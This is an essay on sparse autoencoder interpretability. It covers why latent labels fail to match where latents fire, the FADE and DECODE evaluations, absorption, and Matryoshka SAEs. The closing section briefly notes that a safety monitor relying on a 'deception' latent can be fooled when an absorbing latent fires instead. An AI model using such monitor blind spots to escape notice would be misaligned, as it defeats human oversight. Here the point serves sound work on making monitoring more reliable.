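When a latent doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the problem could lie with the label or with the latent. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) gives an example of a bad label. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under her belt", but its label is just "belt". Most sentences about belts won't make it fire, but the fault is in the label, because the unit tracks a sensible concept that a more careful explainer could have named.

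*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a bad latent from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents has one that fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue" because each name now has its own latent. An accurate label would have to list the missing names, so no explainer could fix this with a neat phrase.

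A latent with a bad label and a latent with an arbitrary boundary could get the same low score on a test that uses text generated from the label. To tell them apart, one can look for a short label that fits the text where the latent fires and excludes the text where it doesn't. If such a label exists, the original label was at fault. If the only accurate label is a list of exceptions, the latent's boundary is arbitrary. That conclusion is always provisional, since someone may later find a pattern in the exceptions.

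### Four measures instead of one

Puri and colleagues argue that a single score hides the cause of a mismatch, so they use four. Each runs from 0 to 1.

- Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the unit. A language model writes text from the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on it with those on random text.
- Responsiveness makes the same comparison with existing text. The researchers pick samples from the strongest activations and from lower levels, and a language model rates whether each one expresses the concept. They drop the ambiguous ones.
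- Purity uses the same rated samples to check whether strong activations occur only on the concept. It falls when unrelated text also activates the unit strongly.
- Faithfulness tests whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

For Clarity and Responsiveness, let $a_c$ be the activation on a random text with the concept and $a_n$ the activation on a random text without it. The score is

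$$\left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Read literally, this formula gives no credit for ties, so a latent that never fires would get a perfect score. Counting each tie as half a win avoids that. If a latent then fires on a share $p$ of the written texts and on none of the random ones, its Clarity is $p$. So for a typical sparse latent, Clarity is close to coverage, at least for the kind of text a language model writes.

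Purity is the average precision. The researchers rank the samples by activation and go down the list, recording at each step $j$ the precision $p_j$ and the share $r_j$ of the concept samples found so far:

$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Faithfulness measures how much multiplying the unit's activation by various factors can raise the share of the model's continuations that express the concept. The score is $(R_{max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the share with the unit set to zero and $R_{max}$ is the highest share any factor produces. If no factor raises the share above $R_0$, the score is zero.

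The "belt" unit has low Clarity but high Responsiveness and Purity. The existing text that activates it most strongly contains the word "belt", so the label seems to fit there. Mentions of ordinary belts are too rare in the other samples to lower Responsiveness or Purity much. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents with this pattern, which they attribute to imprecise labels.

That may be right for most of them, but a latent with arbitrary exceptions, such as one for female words except "Lily" and "Sue", would produce the same pattern. Text written about female characters would often mention Lily, which would lower Clarity, while the strongest activations would still all be female words. The four measures can separate a unit that responds to unrelated things (low Purity) from one that doesn't fire on much of what its label covers (low Clarity), but they can't show whether the missing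 part is arbitrary. Puri and colleagues accept any unit whose description fully covers it, even if it responds to several unrelated topics. By that standard, the female-word latent is fine as long as its label includes the exceptions.

Their results do show that labels cause a good part of the trouble. They tested 1,000 random latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, in SAEs of two widths, with Neuronpedia's labels and with labels from their own prompts:

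| Width and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000, their own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000, their own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Relabeling the same latents raised Clarity by 0.14 in the narrower SAE and 0.17 in the wider one, so the old labels must have caused at least that much of the shortfall. Puri and colleagues had tuned their prompts with help from these measures, though, which gives their labels an advantage. The drop in Clarity from the narrower SAE to the wider one is harder to interpret. Puri and colleagues suggest that the concepts in a wider SAE are finer and so harder to name, but absorption also gets worse with width and would lower Clarity.

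Giving the explainer more evidence of the same sort helped very little. Going from 5 snippets to 50 raised Clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

### Comparing latents in pairs

Kim and colleagues argue that some faults can't be found by examining latents one at a time, however good the measures are. Their example is a pair of latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Latent 13143 fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and latent 13256 fires only on "state". Both labels matched their latents' examples. An expert noticed that the first latent seemed to fire on every "sta" word except "state", but only after reading the two sets of examples side by side.

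DECODE, a system for this kind of inspection, has three stages. Experts first look at pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and judge whether the two divide a concept arbitrarily. They then judge whether each remaining latent's labels match its examples. If the labels don't match, the experts decide why. Each latent has 20 activating examples, three labels from different explainers, and three scores per label: fuzzing, detection, and a comparison of text embeddings.

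Three experts used it on all 16,384 latents of one SAE. Each spent about two hours and judged between 138 and 168 pairs or single latents by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the rest. The totals were:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | The labels match the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
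| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared word form or spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no common pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

A label like "belt" would belong in one of the two "missed" categories, which together contain 5% to 9% of the latents. The experts put far more latents under noisy activation, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the SAE causes most failures and that better explainer prompts wouldn't help with those failures.

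I'd treat these totals as rough, because the classifier sorted more than 99% of the latents and scored well below the experts on a reference set. Kim and colleagues built that set from the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand into a final category. One author decided the reference answers after reading a language model's reasoning. The experts' own judgments had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier. The reference set is mostly ambiguous cases, so the classifier probably does better on the rest.

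As a simpler baseline without human review, Kim and colleagues sorted the latents by fixed thresholds on the scores. They caught only 10% of the noisy latents in the reference set this way and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts caught 67% to 87% in their sessions.

Absorption could be common despite the low counts for incoherent splitting, because by default experts see a pair of latents only if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. In the toy model of absorption, the general and absorbing latents reach 0.71, so experts would see them. But latents 6510 ("starts with S") and 1085 ("short") have similarities of about 0.6 and 0.12 with the S direction. If that direction is all they share, their similarity with each other is only about 0.07, and experts would not see them. The system would then treat both as coherent, and latent 6510 would count as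 well explained by the label "starts with S", because every example would match it.

Even the "sta" case needs one more check, because the expert inferred the exception from only eight examples per latent in the paired view. If "state" made up 30% of the words that start with "sta" (an invented figure), there would be about a 6% chance that none of eight random examples contained it, even if the latent fired on it. Running a few sentences with "state" through the model would show whether the latent fires on that word. DECODE can't do this, and one of the experts asked for the feature.

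### When explainers agree

Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the three explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, much as social scientists trust a category more when several people assign it independently. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one label from the 20 examples. The other two come from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote them from somewhat different inputs.

Agreement among explainer models is useful evidence against a careless or invented label. If three models all produce the label "starts with S", the snippets probably do show S-words. But their agreement isn't evidence that the latent fires on all S-words, because all three labels come from text where it fires. The models would agree on "starts with S" just as often for a latent that doesn't fire on "short" as for one that does.

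Kim and colleagues added the three scores because explainers can share biases. However, none of the scores uses close negatives, so they would rarely catch an exception either.

Disagreement between explainers is more useful than agreement. Latent 14713, for example, has one label about words starting with S and another about the token "S" before punctuation. Testing the latent on a few sentences that fit only the broader label would show which label is closer. Agreement would also be more informative if the explainers were given different evidence, for example if one of them also received close negatives.

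Agreement among people has similar limits. One of the three experts usually read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples, and later changed three verdicts to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. Pooling the experts' work raised macro-F1 to 0.62, but mostly because manual judgments replaced the classifier's guesses. These replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct answers over the three sessions, while majority voting added 9.

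### Finding where the missing cases went

If a general latent misses a group of inputs, the next step is to check which other latents fire on them. Dozens of latents may fire on any token, and most will be unrelated to the misses. The relevant ones fire on nearly all of the missed inputs and rarely on inputs where the general latent works. For latent 6510 and the forms of "short", this comparison should quickly lead to latent 1085.

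Decoder directions can then confirm the suspicion, though they are a weak way of finding candidates from scratch.

The theory of absorption predicts another trace, in the general latent itself. Its encoder weights have to subtract the absorbed cases, but its decoder direction doesn't. In the toy model with one fully absorbed child, this brings the cosine similarity between encoder and decoder down to 0.71. A single word in a real SAE could leave a much fainter trace. Suppose the part of the activation specific to "short" is five times as strong as the S part, roughly matching how strongly latent 1085 fires. The encoder then needs to subtract only a fifth as much of the "short" direction to cancel the S part. With $n$ such exceptions at right angles to each other, the similarity is

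$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.04\,n}}$$

which is 0.98 for one exception and 0.71 for 25. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 0.94 for the latents they examined at layer 6 of Pythia-160M. By this formula, a latent at that median could have about three such exceptions. They cite the figure as evidence against hedging, which they describe as a mismatch between encoder and decoder. But that mismatch is what absorption predicts. In the toy model of hedging, the encoder and decoder blend the concepts in the same way.

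A low similarity between the encoder and decoder therefore suggests that there are exceptions but doesn't identify them, and a high similarity doesn't rule them out. The encoder could also differ from the decoder for other reasons, such as to avoid interference from unrelated concepts.

A fully automatic search would find absorption without starting from a known miss. The proposal described earlier, in the discussion of first letters, looks for two latents that never fire on the same token but have similar effects on a second SAE. It didn't work well when tried on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. High scores were supposed to pick out pairs that looked like absorption when someone tried a few prompts, but convincing cases turned up at both ends of the range, and no gap separated them from the rest.

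There were several types of false alarm. Some pairs of latents seemed unrelated, and their effects may have matched by chance. Other pairs hadn't fired together in about a million prompts but did once someone wrote the right sentence. For example, latents for "starts with E" and "pachyderms" may never fire together until someone tries "elephant". Latents for single tokens can also cause false alarms. Those for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and can't fire on the same token, but neither has absorbed anything from the other.

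False alarms are hard to avoid when testing every pair of latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000 would produce more than 13,000 false alarms. Starting from text where a latent unexpectedly fails to fire narrows the search to the few dozen latents that do fire there.

### Rewriting the label or grouping latents

If the missed cases have something in common, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the label, which takes little effort and works on SAEs that people already use. For example, "belt" can become "the expression 'under someone's belt'" without losing anything. If the missed cases are scattered, as in the vocabulary sweep for "starts with S", an explicit list of exceptions can correct the label.

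A better label makes the description true, but it doesn't make the latent fire on the words it misses. Someone who needs a detector for S-words and learns that latent 6510 skips "short" still has to add something else to detect that word. The list of exceptions also applies to only one SAE.

Labelling a group of latents together restores some coverage. Latents 6510 and 1085 could share the label "starts with S", and the concept would count as present if either fires. This lowers precision very little when the absorbed case always implies the general one, as it does here, because every form of "short" starts with S. It could lower precision a lot when the relationship is looser, such as the one between surgery and hospitals.

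Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They study families of words, such as fruit (apple, banana, pear), and argue that the family is the right unit to measure. When they added a family's general direction to the model's activations, the model became more likely to name the category. Adding a single member's direction had about the same effect. The category therefore doesn't seem to belong to one latent, which is a reason to label the family.

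The evidence comes from one very small model. The researchers had preregistered a test of whether individual latents won on each prompt, and they developed the family measure only after finding that family size dominated the result. They finalized the measure before testing it on new families, where it held up.

Completing a group also takes a lot of work. In the invented sweep from the previous section, latent 6510's counterpart missed 600 of 8,000 S-tokens. Adding a latent for the forms of "short" would recover 12 of them. A latent that covered S-words in capitals could recover 450, but the other 138 might need dozens of latents. Turner and colleagues had the same problem with brain sciences.

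### Training SAEs that absorb less

The alternative is to train an SAE that has fewer holes, such as a Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents trained on the same children's-story model, the latent for female names had no holes, even though the SAE also had a "Lily" latent and a "Sue" latent.

The main test used SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These are the results at an L0 of 40, compared with BatchTopK, the standard design that the Matryoshka version modifies:

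| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% more |

This is a large improvement, though it loses two points of reconstruction and takes 50% more training. The automatic labels scored about as well as those for BatchTopK, which is further evidence that absorption barely affects label scores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still relies on these 2025 figures, so the evidence for the design comes largely from the first-letter task in one model. The 0.05 figure does not show that coverage is 95% for other concepts.

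The design's other drawbacks include hedging, the blending of general and specific concepts, which gets worse in the small first group. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions. In a toy model, they gave the first group's reconstruction error a smaller weight in the training loss, and at the right weight the two effects nearly cancelled. One weight is unlikely to suit all of the thousands of hierarchies in a language model.

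Zhang and colleagues predict a different cost, the loss of specific latents. They consider a penalty of $\lambda$ for each latent that fires, and $k$ related concepts that occur together, each with its own detail of size $\alpha$. An ordinary SAE has to choose between one general latent and $k$ specific ones. The specific latents cost $\lambda(k-1)$ more but avoid an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so they win as long as

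$$\lambda < \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If a Matryoshka SAE always has the general latent, adding a specific latent lowers the total loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. With two concepts, the limit for an ordinary SAE is $2\alpha^2$, so at penalties between $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$ the ordinary SAE would keep the specific latents and the Matryoshka SAE would drop them. This prediction depends on the first group of latents learning the general direction, which Zhang and colleagues state as a condition.

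Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a Matryoshka SAE, keep the latents in its core and first group that matter most for the language model's predictions, and restart training with the encoder weights of those latents frozen. After seven rounds, they build new SAEs around the 197 latents that survived the last two selections. These SAEs had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs.

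In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on how many latents may fire. The usual argument for absorption therefore doesn't apply to them, because silencing a core latent doesn't lower the count. This can't be the whole explanation, since a version with the normal limit showed similar trends. The label scores also fell sharply in the sparsest SAEs, so reducing absorption may have made the latents harder to label. Finding the core took seven full training runs, but anyone can now reuse it with the normal amount of compute.

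Most people don't have to train a new SAE. Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, already use a Matryoshka loss, as Bolik and colleagues note. For new work on those models, it makes more sense to start with one of these SAEs than to repair labels on an older design. If a model has only ordinary SAEs, the choice depends on how many latents matter. Someone who relies on five latents can test them, rewrite their labels and add the missing latents by hand, but someone who needs thousands of reliable latents should probably retrain. Relabelling would be a minor part of the cost of retraining, about $13 for 65,536 latents at the price Paulo and colleagues reported, but earlier findings about particular latents would no longer apply.

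### Labels as a browsing aid

One could object that this asks too much of a label. A label is like a subject heading in a library catalogue, which leads a reader to the right shelf but isn't expected to define exactly what the books contain. Someone who searches Neuronpedia for "female names" wants a few latents to look at and will read the examples before drawing any conclusion, so it does no harm if one of those latents doesn't fire on "Lily".

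Kim and colleagues make a similar point about tools that let users explore a model starting from labels. These tools work well when the user starts with a prompt or a concept and checks what comes up, but badly for finding faults nobody suspects, especially if the labels are unreliable.

A short, slightly broad label is adequate for exploration. It is easier to search than an accurate label with six exceptions, and a researcher looking for ideas to test can correct it later. Such a label can also be adequate for steering, since a latent that fails to fire on many of the inputs its label covers can still steer well.

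Even for browsing, though, the defence covers only the latents that a search returns, because readers can't check the examples of a latent they never see. A search for first letters, for instance, doesn't return the "short" latent.

The defence fails when someone draws a conclusion from a latent not firing. A monitor that clears a conversation because a "deception" latent didn't fire uses the label as a definition, whatever the label's author intended. So does a researcher who measures how often a topic occurs by counting firings, or who zeroes a latent and assumes the concept is gone, when an absorbing latent may still supply it. The same goes for a program that reads labels and never opens the examples. For these uses, the label needs a measured coverage figure and a description of the text it was measured on.
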